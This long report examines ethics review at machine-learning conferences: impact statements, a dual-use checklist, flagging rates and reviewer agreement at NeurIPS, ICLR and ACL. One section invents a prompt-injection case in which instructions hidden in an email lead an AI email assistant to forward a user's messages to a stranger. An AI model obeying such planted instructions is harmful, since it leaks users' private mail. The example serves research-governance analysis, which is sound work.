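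The NeurIPS statements fit much of this pessimism. Ashurst and colleagues judged them against the same list of benefits and dangers, and found evidence that their quality was uneven and that some authors trivialised the task. But they also found that 75% of theory papers included some discussion, even though NeurIPS had told their authors they could decline. The evidence does not show whether the requirement stopped anyone from doing dangerous work, because authors wrote the statements after finishing the research.

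Prunkl and colleagues recommended clearer guidance, worked examples, prizes for good statements and more help from outside experts. They also wanted the field to find ways to protect authors from legal or reputational damage when they disclose a risk. This last point deserves more attention than it has received, because without such protection, authors who describe risks frankly are more exposed to criticism than those who are evasive.

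### A checklist for dual use

In *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues designed a checklist specifically for dual use in language technology. They first ran an online survey from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who started it, 48 finished, mostly academics in Europe and North America. One respondent who finished wrote "Please don't ruin science," but people who already cared about misuse were probably more likely to finish.

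In the survey, 77% of respondents said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The most common approach to preventing misuse was to do nothing (32%). Another 23% tried to choose tasks they thought were hard to misuse. Only 38% felt positive about their institutions' support.

Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as malicious reuse of something that its creators made without harmful intent. This definition is narrower than usual because it leaves out accidental harm. They also exclude work whose main use is harmful, so it is unclear how they would classify an attack tool that researchers built to improve security.

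Their checklist has eight questions:

1. Did the authors state the intended use of what they created?
2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance?
3. Could it have a military application?
4. Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
5. Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example by spreading disinformation?
6. Did the authors use resources from their institution or elsewhere to limit misuse?
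7. Did their institution give them ethics training that covered misuse?
8. Did its ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it?

These questions are more concrete than a general request to discuss negative impacts, and an author could answer them at the start of a project as well as before publication. Surveillance and disinformation have their own questions because survey respondents often mentioned them. Respondents also mentioned crime, but Kaffee and colleagues left it out because they considered it too broad and thought the other questions would cover it. An attack that steals money would therefore have to go under question 4, and the list has no separate question for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons.

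A greater weakness is that none of the questions covers how likely or severe the harm is. Almost any capable language model would require a yes to questions 2 to 5, and so would a far more dangerous one. Answers to the last three questions depend partly on the researcher's employer. A researcher at a small company without an ethics board would answer no to question 8 even for harmless work. Kaffee and colleagues present the checklist as a starting point for discussion and want institutions to do more.

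### Rewriting a statement for an attack paper

An invented example shows what a more useful statement could contain. A team has found that it can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant, on reading the message, forwards other emails from the user's inbox to a stranger. The team's first impact statement reads:

> We expose a weakness in AI email assistants. Malicious actors could misuse this research, as they could any security work. We hope our findings will encourage the community to build more robust systems, and we believe the benefits outweigh the risks.

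With this paragraph, the team could truthfully tell NeurIPS that it had discussed positive and negative impacts. But the team doesn't identify the malicious actors or explain what they could do now that they couldn't do before. It also leaves the remedy to "the community" and gives no reason for its conclusion about benefits. The same paragraph could fit another attack paper with two or three words changed.

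The second version reads:

> The most likely misuser is a fraudster who wants a company's invoices and has an email account but little technical skill. Fraudsters could already hide instructions in an email, but they had to write them by hand, and in our tests handwritten instructions worked 6% of the time. Our program writes them automatically and succeeds 58% of the time. The attack works on assistants that read incoming mail and can send messages without asking the user. We confirmed it on three commercial products and told all three companies 90 days before submission. Two now make the user approve each message, which cut our success rate to 3%. The third has not fixed the flaw, so we do not name it or print the emails that worked on it. We will share our program only with security researchers whose identity and employer we have checked. A skilled programmer could still rebuild it from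 this paper, probably within two weeks.

This statement is 156 words long, shorter than the average NeurIPS statement of 2020. Naming a fraudster with little skill makes the decision about the program easier to assess, because restricting access would stop such a person but not a well-funded intelligence agency. Companies that the team did not test can also use the description of affected assistants to check whether their own products send messages without approval.

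The 6% and 58% figures are the most useful because they show how much the paper adds to what a fraudster could already do. They also make the paper look more dangerous than the first version did, so an ethics reviewer who had passed over the vague paragraph might now object. Prunkl and colleagues describe this incentive problem. Reviewers who want honest statements would have to avoid judging a paper more harshly for describing a risk frankly than for not mentioning it.

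Reviewers could examine the experiments behind the success rates and ask the program chairs to confirm confidentially that the companies had been contacted, so that the authors stayed anonymous. The estimate of two weeks is only a guess, though a security specialist could judge whether it was reasonable. Reviewers also face a difficult decision about timing, because one product is still vulnerable and a determined reader could identify it by testing the few assistants on the market.

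## How papers are flagged and how many are missed

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS normally see a paper only if someone on the program committee flags it, even when the paper describes a danger frankly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that getting the right papers flagged was their biggest challenge in 2021.

### What a reviewer does to flag a paper

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the form NeurIPS used in 2021. Every technical reviewer had to answer yes or no to "Should this paper be sent for ethics review?" Reviewers who answered yes could then tick the kinds of expertise the paper needed from a list of seven areas, or tick "I don't know", and could describe the problem in a separate box. A yes alone was enough to send a paper to ethics reviewers.

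Area chairs can also flag papers. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) note that some flags come later, during discussion or when area chairs and program chairs look at a paper. In 2026, NeurIPS tells area chairs to make sure "any questionable papers are flagged" before they write their first meta-review. This gives each paper a second check, although the area chair's main job is also to judge the science.

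NeurIPS's ethics chairs reported that in 2022, reviewers who flagged a paper had no way to give a reason beyond the listed categories, so ethics reviewers sometimes struggled to work out what the concern was. They passed on a suggestion to make a comment box compulsory and to publish examples of when to use the flag.

NeurIPS chose a weaker remedy for 2023, requiring main-track reviewers to name at least one area and removing the "I don't know" option (NeurIPS, 2023). The area helps the organisers find a suitable ethics reviewer but gives little detail about the concern. If a reviewer ticks "Privacy and security" for an attack on a chatbot, the ethics reviewer still has to guess whether the problem is the attack itself, personal data in the experiments or a failure to warn the company.

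NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) and the 2026 handbook both describe the question in a single line, which asks reviewers to flag papers with ethical issues and refers them to the conference's ethics rules. Neither mentions a requirement that reviewers give a reason.

Reviewers for the NeurIPS 2026 evaluations and datasets track don't have to flag problems they can handle themselves. For example, NeurIPS says that if a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails seems to lack proper access controls, a reviewer who doesn't know the field's usual practice should flag it. A reviewer who finds racist or misogynistic material in a benchmark of news articles, and knows how the authors could fix the problem, should just tell them.

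This rule keeps routine cases from reaching ethics reviewers, but it relies on technical reviewers to recognise the limits of their knowledge. A reviewer who wrongly believes a set of hacking tasks is harmless has no reason to flag it.

Other venues ask for more explanation. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* ask reviewers to outline the concern when they flag a paper. They also list common mistakes, such as flagging every paper that uses data or human annotators. FAccT (2026) provides a checkbox and a dedicated field for details. It expects reviewers only to judge whether an expert should look at the concern, not to prove it.

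### No category for dangerous capabilities

NeurIPS has published three years of figures on how many papers reviewers flagged in each area. The figures for 2022 and 2023 cover the main track only, and a paper can appear in more than one row.

| Area | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate data and algorithm evaluation | 22 | 35 | 83 |
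| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Failure to comply with the code of ethics | – | – | 53 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| "I don't know" | not given | 38 | – |
| No area | not given | 80 | – |

None of these areas is specific to dangerous capabilities, or to dual use more broadly. An attack paper could go under "Privacy and security", although the form's example for that area was consent. A benchmark of cyber-offence skills could go under "Inappropriate potential applications", where the example was human rights. Both areas also include papers with different problems, such as mishandled personal data or face recognition, so the table can't show how many dual-use papers reviewers flagged or whether the number was rising.

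The percentages that NeurIPS published for 2023 also appear to be wrong. The published figure for discrimination, bias and fairness is 33.7% of flagged papers, but 122 out of 395 is 30.9%. Dividing by 362, the main-track total for 2022, gives 33.7%, and using the same divisor gives every other percentage published for 2023.

The 2023 chairs wrote that reviewers had flagged discrimination, bias and fairness at nearly triple the previous year's rate. With the correct total, the share rose from 13.0% to 30.9%, a factor of 2.4. Some of this rise may come from the new form, which required reviewers to pick a named area. In 2022, 80 flagged papers had no area and 38 were marked "I don't know", so the named areas were bound to grow under the new form.

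By 2024, NeurIPS had given ethics reviewers a different list of eight areas. The new list combined privacy with copyright and consent, and made "Safety and security" a separate area, with the misuse of autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes as examples. This suits attack papers better than the old list did. The 2026 form also has a "Safety and security" category, but it would cover deepfakes and ordinary software flaws as well as dangerous capabilities. NeurIPS would have to publish a finer breakdown before anyone could count the dangerous-capability papers.

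### How many papers reviewers flag

The totals cover all ethical concerns together:

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share | Tracks included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | Main |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.37% | Main and datasets |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.77% | Main and datasets |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.48% | Main and datasets |

The 2021 figure is not quite comparable with the others. NeurIPS launched its datasets and benchmarks track that year and at first left it out of ethics review. The organisers added it partway through, and reviewers flagged 10 of its papers, which the table excludes. For the main track alone, the share flagged was 2.9% in 2021, 3.48% in 2022 and 3.20% in 2023. Bengio and colleagues give the 2021 total as 264 in one place and 265 in another.

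The 2022 ethics chairs counted 500 flagged papers that year, 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. The 2023 chairs gave a total of 474 for the same conference, with 362 in the main track and 112 in the datasets track. Papers counted under the wrong track can't fully explain the difference, because the main track count fell by 57 while the datasets count rose by only 31. The 2023 chairs called their statistics preliminary and did not explain the change. The table uses their figures because they come with the number of submissions to each track. The earlier count would make the 2022 share 4.6%.

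Reviewers flag dataset papers far more often than others. They flagged a quarter of submissions to the dataset track in 2022 and 11% in 2023. The 2023 chairs were "heartened" by this fall and took it as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously. They may be right, but the share could also have fallen a long way just because reviewers flagged fewer papers by mistake. The 2022 chairs had found no apparent ethical issue in 50 of the 81 dataset papers they counted as flagged.

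NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2024) shows the largest increase in flagged papers, from 502 in 2023 to 958 in 2024. Submissions grew by 31% over the same period, and the datasets track grew faster than the main one. If reviewers had flagged papers in each track at the 2023 rates, they would have flagged about 700 in 2024, so growth in submissions doesn't explain the other 250 or so. Submissions may have become riskier, or reviewers may have become more cautious or flagged more papers by mistake. The fact sheet doesn't divide the total by track or area, so it is impossible to tell why the number rose this much.

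NeurIPS's 2025 reviewer guidelines and 2026 call for ethics reviewers don't give the number of papers that reviewers flag. Outsiders can't count these papers either, because NeurIPS doesn't publicly label them.

ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched those reviews for the ethics checkbox and found 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. They found 2,498 across the five years, 44% of them from 2026.

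This tenfold rise also covers every kind of concern, and ICLR received many more papers over the period. Some of the 2026 flags may be unrelated to harm to society, because by then ICLR treated invented references and other hallucinations as ethics violations. The search would also miss concerns that reviewers wrote in their reviews without ticking the box.

### When two committees read the same papers

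The best evidence on how reliably reviewers flag papers comes from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS. The program chairs chose 10% of submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The committees didn't know about the experiment. It covered 882 papers, not counting those withdrawn or desk-rejected before the first reviews came out.

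One set of committees flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were in both groups.

| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If one committee flagged a paper, there was therefore only about a 13% chance that the other did too. That is low, but higher than expected by chance. If both committees had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 ÷ 882), and on three or more only about 2% of the time.

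A common way to express this kind of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The formula is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The calculation has three steps:

1. The committees agreed on the 3 papers that both flagged and the 840 that neither flagged. Observed agreement is 843 ÷ 882, or 0.9558.
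2. By chance, both would flag a paper with probability (23 ÷ 882) × (22 ÷ 882), or 0.0007. Both would leave it unflagged with probability (859 ÷ 882) × (860 ÷ 882), or 0.9496. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.9503.
3. Kappa is (0.9558 − 0.9503) ÷ (1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11.

Raw agreement is misleading here. At the first step, the two committees agreed on almost 96% of papers, but nearly all of those were papers that neither flagged. If the committees had flagged papers at random at the same rate, they would have agreed on 95%.

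In the same experiment, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23.0% of the papers. Random decisions would have produced 35.1% disagreement, so kappa was about 0.35. Researchers often complain that acceptance at NeurIPS is a lottery, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. Measured by kappa, ethics flags were considerably less consistent than acceptance decisions.

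The comparison needs some caution because kappa tends to be low when the thing being judged is rare, as ethics flags are, and because the result depends on very few papers. With the same number of flags on each side, an overlap of two papers instead of three would give a kappa of 0.07, and an overlap of four would give 0.16. Beygelzimer and colleagues don't report which concerns the three shared papers raised, so agreement on dual-use papers could be better or worse than the average.

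Other evidence from that year is consistent with the experiment. Of all flagged submissions, 97% were flagged by just one of their reviewers, and only eight were flagged by more than one. Some reviewers may have left the box blank because they thought one flag was enough, but that can't explain the experiment's result, because neither committee knew the other existed. Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern outside NeurIPS. In the 25 full ICLR review histories they read, usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern.

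Biologists sometimes estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, but this method can't reliably estimate the number of problem papers. It assumes that every flag marks a real problem and that all problems are equally easy to spot, and neither is true here. An overlap of three is also too small to support an estimate.

### Flags on papers without an ethical problem

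Many flags turn out to be mistaken. Of the 202 papers that received two ethics reviews in 2021, 61% had at least one ethics reviewer who found no ethical issue, and in 58% of those cases the other reviewer agreed. Both reviewers therefore found no issue in about 35% of the papers, or roughly 70.

Bengio and colleagues identified two common causes of mistaken flags. Some reviewers flagged papers they didn't like, for example because the results were badly presented. Others flagged plagiarism, which was a matter for the program chairs. The second mistake was the organisers' fault, because the form gave plagiarism as an example of an ethical issue. They called this easy to fix, but the 2022 categories still included plagiarism, and reviewers flagged 63 papers for research integrity in 2023. The 2024 list did not include research integrity.

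In 2022, reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without naming an area, so the ethics chairs had to read those papers themselves. They found no apparent ethical issue in 103, about a quarter of the 419 papers in their count. The true number of mistaken flags may be higher, because the chairs didn't publish a similar figure for the other 304.

A mistaken flag does less harm than a missed paper, but it takes up time that ethics reviewers could spend on a hazardous paper. In 2024, NeurIPS had 377 ethics reviewers and asked each to review up to five papers, for a maximum of 1,885 reviews. Giving each of that year's 958 flagged papers two reviews, as the organisers tried to do for flagged papers in 2021, would have required 1,916. Even in 2021, 14 of the 264 flagged papers received no ethics review.

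### Papers that nobody flagged

The organisers can't count the papers they missed, but they have found some by searching. Late in the 2021 review process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. They also searched for work on surveillance and on generating biometric data, such as faces and voices. Both searches turned up papers that reviewers should have flagged, though the chairs didn't publish how many.

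They recommended that future organisers run such searches systematically and early, so that papers with common problems would go to ethics reviewers automatically. The 2022 chairs searched again, for terms such as "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "biometric data generation". They also added a list of withdrawn datasets to the ethics guidelines, so that authors and reviewers could check papers against it themselves.

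A search for these terms would not find a typical dual-use paper. The chairs chose subjects that had needed extra scrutiny in earlier years, so the search was best at finding papers on subjects reviewers already knew to look for. Both years' searches would have missed a study of how well a language model plans a cyberattack, or of software that designs toxic molecules, unless it mentioned surveillance or biometrics.

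Choosing better search terms for dual use is hard. A withdrawn dataset is easier to search for because its name is distinctive and anyone who uses the data has to mention it. Words such as "attack" and "adversarial" appear in many harmless papers on robustness, "toxicity" usually means offensive language in papers about chatbots, and "exploit" is an ordinary verb. Narrower terms such as "nerve agent" or "malware" would produce a manageable list, but they would miss the teams that most needed advice, those that had not thought about misuse and described their work only as drug discovery or program analysis.

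In 2026, reviewers in the NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track receive an automatically generated report on each new dataset. It shows whether the files are accessible and whether the authors have filled in fields on matters such as bias, sensitive information and intended use. Under the guidelines, reviewers judge the content of those fields themselves. A dataset of working attack prompts could pass the automatic check if its documentation was complete.

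Ethics reviewers provide another partial safeguard. Under the 2024 guidelines, they should look for concerns that the technical reviewers didn't flag, as well as those they did. They might, for example, find working malware in the appendix of a paper that was flagged only for missing consent forms. But no ethics reviewer will read a paper that nobody flagged.

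## Who the ethics reviewers are and how they judge a paper

Ethics reviewers are volunteers. NeurIPS had 105 in 2021 and 641 in 2025. It has published much more about how many there are than about whether any of them could judge a paper on cyberattacks or toxic molecules.

### Recruitment and workload

In 2022, NeurIPS invited 328 people with backgrounds in AI ethics, and 128 agreed to take part. The next year, it wrote again to everyone it had contacted and added an open call, which brought the total to 396. It also found 76 people willing to do emergency reviews, which cover missing reviews and papers flagged late.

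NeurIPS linked to an online sign-up form in its 2024 call for ethics reviewers, and its 2026 call also relies on self-nomination. The only requirement stated in the 2026 call is that volunteers be "able and willing". The form may include questions about their expertise, and the two ethics review chairs, from Microsoft Research and Intel, may choose among the applicants.

| Year | Ethics reviewers | Flagged papers | Reviews per person, at two per paper |
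|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 105 | 265 | 5.0 |
| 2022 | 128 | 474 | 7.4 |
| 2023 | 396 | 502 | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 377 | 958 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 641 | not given | – |

The last column is an estimate that assumes two reviews for every flagged paper. The true figure for 2022 was probably lower, because the ethics chairs checked 115 of the flagged papers themselves. The 2023 open call cut the workload sharply, but the jump in flags in 2024 brought it back to its 2021 level.

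NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,921 technical reviewers for 2025, or about 34 for every ethics reviewer. With a limit of five papers each, the 641 ethics reviewers could have given two reviews to about 1,600 papers, or 7.4% of that year's 21,575 submissions. Reviewers had flagged 5.5% of submissions in 2024, so the pool was probably big enough unless that share rose steeply again.

Time is a tighter constraint. Ethics reviewers had two weeks in the main period of 2026, and ICML overlapped with most of the first week. A reviewer with five papers had about three days for each. In 2021 the organisers had not required ethics reviewers to read papers in full, but Bengio and colleagues found that reviewers who didn't could hardly judge whether authors had thought about a problem. The authors' pointers in the paper checklist were not enough. In three days a reviewer can read an attack paper closely,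 but can rarely run its code and test whether the attack also works on other products.

The language technology conferences started with smaller groups. The chairs of the 2021 ethics committee at NAACL began with researchers they knew, asked them for more names, and recruited 38 reviewers. Including the two chairs, the committee represented 22 countries. The chairs wanted several cultural perspectives on the harms of language technology. They never assigned reviewers a paper from their own country, to reduce the risk that reviewers would face consequences for a critical review.

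ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* sets a target of at least 150 active reviewers "across topics" for the 2025 conference and tells the chairs to keep a database for their successors. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the previous year's chairs said the major issue for future conferences was the difficulty of predicting how many papers would need ethics review, and so how many reviewers to recruit.

### The dispute over expertise

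NeurIPS published a breakdown of its ethics reviewers' expertise for 2021. Both reviewers and papers could have several areas. The last column again assumes two reviews per paper.

| Area | Reviewers with this expertise | Papers flagged | Reviews needed per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 | 34 | 0.7 |
| Data and algorithm evaluation | 43 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Responsible research practice | 45 | 30 | 1.3 |
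| Inappropriate applications and impact | 47 | 52 | 2.2 |
| Privacy and security | 34 | 51 | 3.0 |
| Research integrity | 24 | 47 | 3.9 |
| Legal compliance | 13 | 28 | 4.3 |

Almost nine in ten ethics reviewers had expertise in fairness and about a third had expertise in privacy and security, although reviewers flagged more papers for privacy and security. These numbers alone don't show that NeurIPS recruited the wrong people for dual-use papers. There were three reviews per privacy and security expert, which was below the average load of four to five papers, and the shortage of lawyers was worse.

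The label is a bigger problem than the number of reviewers, because it would cover both a data protection specialist and someone who breaks into computer systems for a living. The table cannot show how many of the 34 could read an exploit and judge how dangerous it is.

That judgement requires knowledge of the paper's field. For the invented benchmark of cyberattack tasks, a reviewer would need to know how many computers still run the unpatched programs and whether criminals already have tools as good as the team's agent. For software that proposes toxic molecules, the important facts include how hard the molecules are to make and whether suppliers restrict the ingredients. A biologist judging a model that plans laboratory work would ask which steps an untrained person could carry out from written instructions and which require skills that people learn only by practising in a lab.

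In all these cases, the reviewer tries to estimate how much the paper adds to what a malicious reader could already do. A specialist in fairness can still give useful advice, for example by noticing that the authors never contacted the affected company. But a reviewer without the technical knowledge has to guess how large the danger is or rely on the authors' account of it.

The categories that conferences use to match papers with ethics reviewers do not mention these fields. On ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), technical reviewers choose the expertise an ethics reviewer should have from much the same broad areas that NeurIPS offered in 2021. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reprints a form with the NeurIPS categories, which are no more specific. The "Safety and security" area that NeurIPS gave its ethics reviewers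 in 2024 is more relevant, but it would not distinguish a malware analyst from an expert on deepfakes.

NeurIPS and ACL do not mention knowledge of malware or pathogens in their published accounts of how they recruit ethics reviewers, though some of the volunteers surely have it. If the organisers list a virologist under "responsible research practice", a program that assigns papers by category cannot pick out that person for a paper on pathogens.

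Bengio and colleagues answered the charge of narrowness by writing that they had deliberately sought people from a wide range of disciplines, many outside machine learning, because the problems ranged from consent to the effects of a technology on society. They also conceded that their list of areas was imperfect, since they had based it on the previous year's common issues and their own expectations.

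A list of categories made this way suits frequent problems. A rare but severe hazard may never be flagged often enough to get its own category, and the organisers then have less reason to recruit reviewers with expertise in it. The following year's ethics chairs reported that the categories "did not enable easy matching between papers and reviewers" and suggested adding more.

A conference could reasonably decide not to fill the pool with weapons specialists, because it might receive only a few papers a year that need a virologist, while hundreds raise questions about data and consent. An on-call list would suit these numbers better, and a specialist on it might read one paper every two years. Area chairs already ask outside experts about unfamiliar technical questions, and Bengio and colleagues modeled ethics review on that practice.

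The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, compared three ways to staff ethics review in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024). Technical reviewers could assess ethics themselves, but might not be qualified. Area chairs have more experience, but might have too many papers. The association preferred a separate committee with experts in "human subjects research, privacy/security, philosophy, and so on", a list that does not name biology or chemistry.

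Security conferences have less of a problem with attack papers because their technical reviewers are security researchers. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, also has an ethics committee that checks papers with significant ethical or legal concerns. Cranor and colleagues quote a USENIX guide's warning to authors that university review boards are not expected to understand computer security research. Likewise, an ethics reviewer whose experience is in fairness may not understand an attack paper, and a security specialist may not understand a paper on pathogens.

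Authors may also take criticism less seriously when the reviewer is poorly matched to the paper. Nishi and colleagues read rebuttals in which authors treated an ethical concern as a dispute about disciplinary conventions or missing background knowledge. One author they interviewed complained that computer scientists had concentrated on a single aspect of an interdisciplinary paper. Nishi and colleagues recommend matching reviewers to papers more closely by field so that authors find the criticism more credible. Only three authors agreed to interviews, and they were talking about peer reviewers in general, so the interviews are weak evidence about ethics reviewers.

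Language models could help by reading every submission and picking out those that need a specialist. The published accounts of ethics review at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, ICLR in 2023 and ACL in 2024 contain no mention of this use. Confidentiality would be one obstacle, since the ACM's policy, which Cranor and colleagues quote, bars reviewers from uploading submissions to any outside system without a guarantee of confidentiality. A conference would have particular reason to follow that rule for a paper containing a working attack.

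### Who sees a flagged paper

At some conferences, the chairs screen flagged papers and send only some of them to ethics reviewers. At NAACL 2021, the chairs cut 156 flagged papers to 113, mostly by removing those that reviewers had flagged without giving a reason. At ACL 2024, reviewers flagged 391 papers and the chairs chose 75 for full ethics review. Attacks on large language models were one of the three most prominent themes among the papers reviewed, and the chairs recommended that authors follow norms from security research.

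At ICLR in 2023, the program chairs divided 190 flagged papers between themselves and an ethics committee, which discussed at least 20 in detail. The chairs kept papers on models with possible ethical biases, such as language models, if nobody had deployed the system and there was no immediate harm. They sent other concerns that were "tricky to conclude" to the committee.

ICLR wrote the test of immediate harm with bias in mind, and it would work badly for dual-use research. A dangerous-capability paper usually describes a system in a laboratory, and any harm would come later, through someone else. The program chairs, who were not ethics specialists, might send such a paper to the committee as a tricky case or handle it themselves, depending on how they classified it.

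ICLR gave priority for ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and reviewed lower-scoring ones only if they were being considered for acceptance. This saves effort, but researchers who submit a weak and hazardous paper may get no ethical advice before they take it elsewhere.

### The task that reviewers receive

In its 2024 guidelines, NeurIPS told ethics reviewers to treat a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists, and to "validate or disprove this claim". It expected that some flagged papers would have no problem, and asked reviewers to consider whether a concern was specific to one culture. Reviewers then had to judge whether the authors had done enough to reduce the risk, even if they had not removed it completely, and could recommend further steps.

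This procedure works well for a claim such as "the authors did not get consent", which a reviewer can check against the paper. But a reviewer can't disprove the claim that somebody might misuse a result, because almost any capable method has a conceivable misuse, and can't validate it in a week, because the harm has not happened. For a dual-use paper, the reviewer has to ask instead how likely and how severe the harm would be, and NeurIPS did not explain how to answer that.

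The 2026 call for volunteers has milder wording. It omits the instruction to validate or disprove a claim and refers readers to the conference's general ethics guidelines for reviewers.

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as one where the work carries an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research on language technology. Reviewers should tie each issue to a clause of the ACL's code of ethics and suggest how the authors could address it. The guidelines list dual use under failures to consider how an application might harm people or to discuss ways of preventing that harm.

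Norms are a questionable baseline for hazardous work. If researchers have already published fifty ways around chatbot safeguards, the fifty-first is within the norms, even if it is the first that works on every product. ACL Rolling Review also tells ethics reviewers not to comment on experimental design. That keeps them from repeating the technical review, but an attack's danger depends largely on how well it works, and the experiments are the evidence for that. An ethics reviewer who doubts a reported success rate would have to raise it with the technical reviewers.

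The sample reviews in the guidelines show what ACL Rolling Review considers good practice. One concerns a system that could reveal that people are gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release the model, data or code. In one of the bad examples, the reviewer complains that a paper "will lead to biases in how medical diagnoses are made" but cites no clause and offers no remedy. None of the samples concerns an attack or a weapon, so a reviewer of a cyber-offence paper has no sample to follow.

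NAACL gave its ethics reviewers more open questions in 2021. They described any concerns about how the authors did the research, what impact the technology might have and how the authors wrote about it, and suggested improvements. They also recommended acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection on ethical grounds. The conference's software could not produce a separate form, so they filled in the ordinary technical form and entered default answers to the questions that didn't apply.

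In 2021, NeurIPS authors responded to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews that Bengio and colleagues counted, or 31%.

### How often two ethics reviewers agree

On 61% of the 202 NeurIPS papers with two ethics reviews in 2021, at least one reviewer ticked a box to say that there was no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other reviewer disagreed. These percentages are enough to reconstruct how often the two agreed:

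| Two reviewers' judgements | Calculation | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both saw no issue | 0.61 × 0.58 | 35.4% |
| They split | 0.61 × 0.42 | 25.6% |
| Both saw an issue | 1 − 0.61 | 39.0% |

The reviewers therefore agreed on 74.4% of papers. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance agreement. On average, a reviewer saw no issue in 48.2% of papers (the 35.4% where both saw none, plus half of the 25.6% where they split) and saw an issue in the other 51.8%. Two reviewers answering at random at these rates would agree on 0.482² + 0.518² = 50.1% of papers, so kappa is (0.744 − 0.501) ÷ (1 − 0.501), or about 0.49.

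The calculation assumes that the two reviewers are interchangeable, that an unticked box means the reviewer saw an issue, and that neither reviewer had read the other's answer first. Ethics reviewers joined the discussion of each paper, so some of the agreement may come from reviewers influencing each other. With only 202 papers, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.37 to 0.61.

The reviewers agreed less on a second question, whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. At least one reviewer answered no for 82% of papers, and in 43% of those cases the other answered yes. The two therefore split on 35.3% of papers and agreed on 64.7%. The same calculation puts chance agreement at 54.1%, so kappa is about 0.23.

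This second result is hard to interpret because some reviewers seem to have answered a question that didn't apply. Both reviewers saw no issue on 35% of papers, yet at least one reviewer said on 82% of papers that the authors had failed to acknowledge the issue. These shares add up to 117%, so on at least 17% of papers, or about 35, at least one reviewer faulted the authors for not acknowledging an issue that neither reviewer saw. Hiding the question about acknowledgment from reviewers who had ticked "no issue" would have produced cleaner figures, and perhaps a higher kappa.

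Both kappa values are above the 0.11 for flags in the same year's experiment. If one ethics reviewer saw an issue, there was a 75% chance that the other did too, while a second committee flagged only 13% of the papers that the first had flagged. But the ethics reviewers had an easier task, because somebody had already picked out the papers and often named the type of concern, whereas the committees had to find a few problem papers among hundreds. The rarity of flags probably lowered the committees' kappa too. The higher agreement therefore does not prove that ethics reviewers have better judgement than technical reviewers.

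The 2021 figures combine all types of ethical concern, and NeurIPS has not published comparable figures for later years. Reviewers could well agree less than average on dual-use papers, because each has to make their own estimate of future misuse, while a missing consent form is something they can both confirm by reading the paper.

Conferences differ in how they handle disagreement between reviewers. NAACL asked reviewers who disagreed to discuss the paper, and the committee chairs then made a recommendation. In 2024, ACL paired one reviewer with one chair, and only one of the 56 decisions the chairs reported was that a paper had no issue. The chairs had already removed most of the doubtful flags, so reviewers spent little time on papers without a problem. But the same small group of chairs both selected the papers and helped to judge them, so if a chair missed a hazard during selection,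 nobody else would have looked for it.

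## How ethics concerns affect acceptance

Ethics reviewers only advise the program committee, even when two of them agree that a paper is dangerous. In 2026, NeurIPS reserves rejection on ethical grounds for rare cases in which a submission has "grossly violated" the code of ethics, but it doesn't define a gross violation. A dual-use paper is unlikely to count as one unless it falls under one of the code's two bans, because a paper can satisfy most of the other clauses on misuse by discussing the danger.

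Other conferences similarly have ethics reviewers make recommendations and chairs make the decisions. In the NeurIPS datasets track in 2022, the ethics chairs wrote a justification whenever they recommended rejection or conditional acceptance, and the track chairs decided. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 security and privacy researchers, including people who had chaired program and ethics committees, and found that ethics committees at the leading security conferences have no formal power to reject a paper either. Committee members can question the authors before making a recommendation, and the program chairs then decide. The chairs sometimes publish a paper with a statement on its ethics attached, as SIGCOMM did in 2015.

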